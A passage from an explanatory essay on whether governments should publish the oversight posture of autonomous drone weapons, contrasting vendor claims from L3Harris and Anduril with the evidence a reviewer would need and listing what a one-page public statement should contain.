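The case for keeping the general posture secret is weaker. An enemy who knew that the drones hold fire when they lose their link would have more reason to jam them, but would probably try jamming anyway and soon notice the result. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether its army's weapons may choose their own targets, and publishing the posture wouldn't reveal how the recognition software works.

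Publishing everything could also make the record less candid. Chiulli might have written a softer memo if it had been meant for the public, and Garciga told Stone that frank communication with vendors is important. An army can give such memos to cleared inspectors and congressional staff at once, withhold them from the public while the flaws remain open to attack, and publish a summary after the repairs. The summary should have a deadline, because an army that can wait until every flaw is fixed may never publish it.

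Vendors' brochures can't supply the missing record. L3Harris wrote its AMORPHOUS sheet to interest buyers, so readers shouldn't expect a test report in it. The table lists some vendors' claims alongside the evidence a reviewer would want.

| Vendor's claim | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| AMORPHOUS "removes complexity and cognitive overload" | Operators' workload and missed mistakes, measured at several swarm sizes |
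| It "ensures mission success in degraded environments" | What the drones do after losing contact, including whether they may still attack |
| Users can hand over control | A log showing who was in charge at each moment, and tests of handovers during an attack |
| Its developers use modelling and simulation to create tactics | A comparison of the simulations with field trials, including the failures |
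| One team using Anduril's software in an NGC2 exercise was "firing digitally in seconds" | Who approved each shot, how long they had, and whether they rejected any planted errors |

Anduril published the last claim on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Chiulli's memo. The claim and the memo could both be accurate, since the prototype may have fired howitzers much faster than the old equipment while keeping no record of what its users did.

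### What a public statement should contain

A government could describe a weapon's oversight posture on one page without revealing how to defeat it. The page would need to give:

- which steps the software may take alone, and whether a person approves each target
- what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond or the link fails
- how many targets one approval can cover, and when it expires
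- how many drones and pending approvals one operator may handle
- who can change these settings, and whether the system logs the change
- which official approved this mode, or which exemption or waiver applies
- who tested the operator's ability to stop an attack, in what conditions, and how often it failed
- who investigates a wrongful engagement, and by what date they must publish a summary
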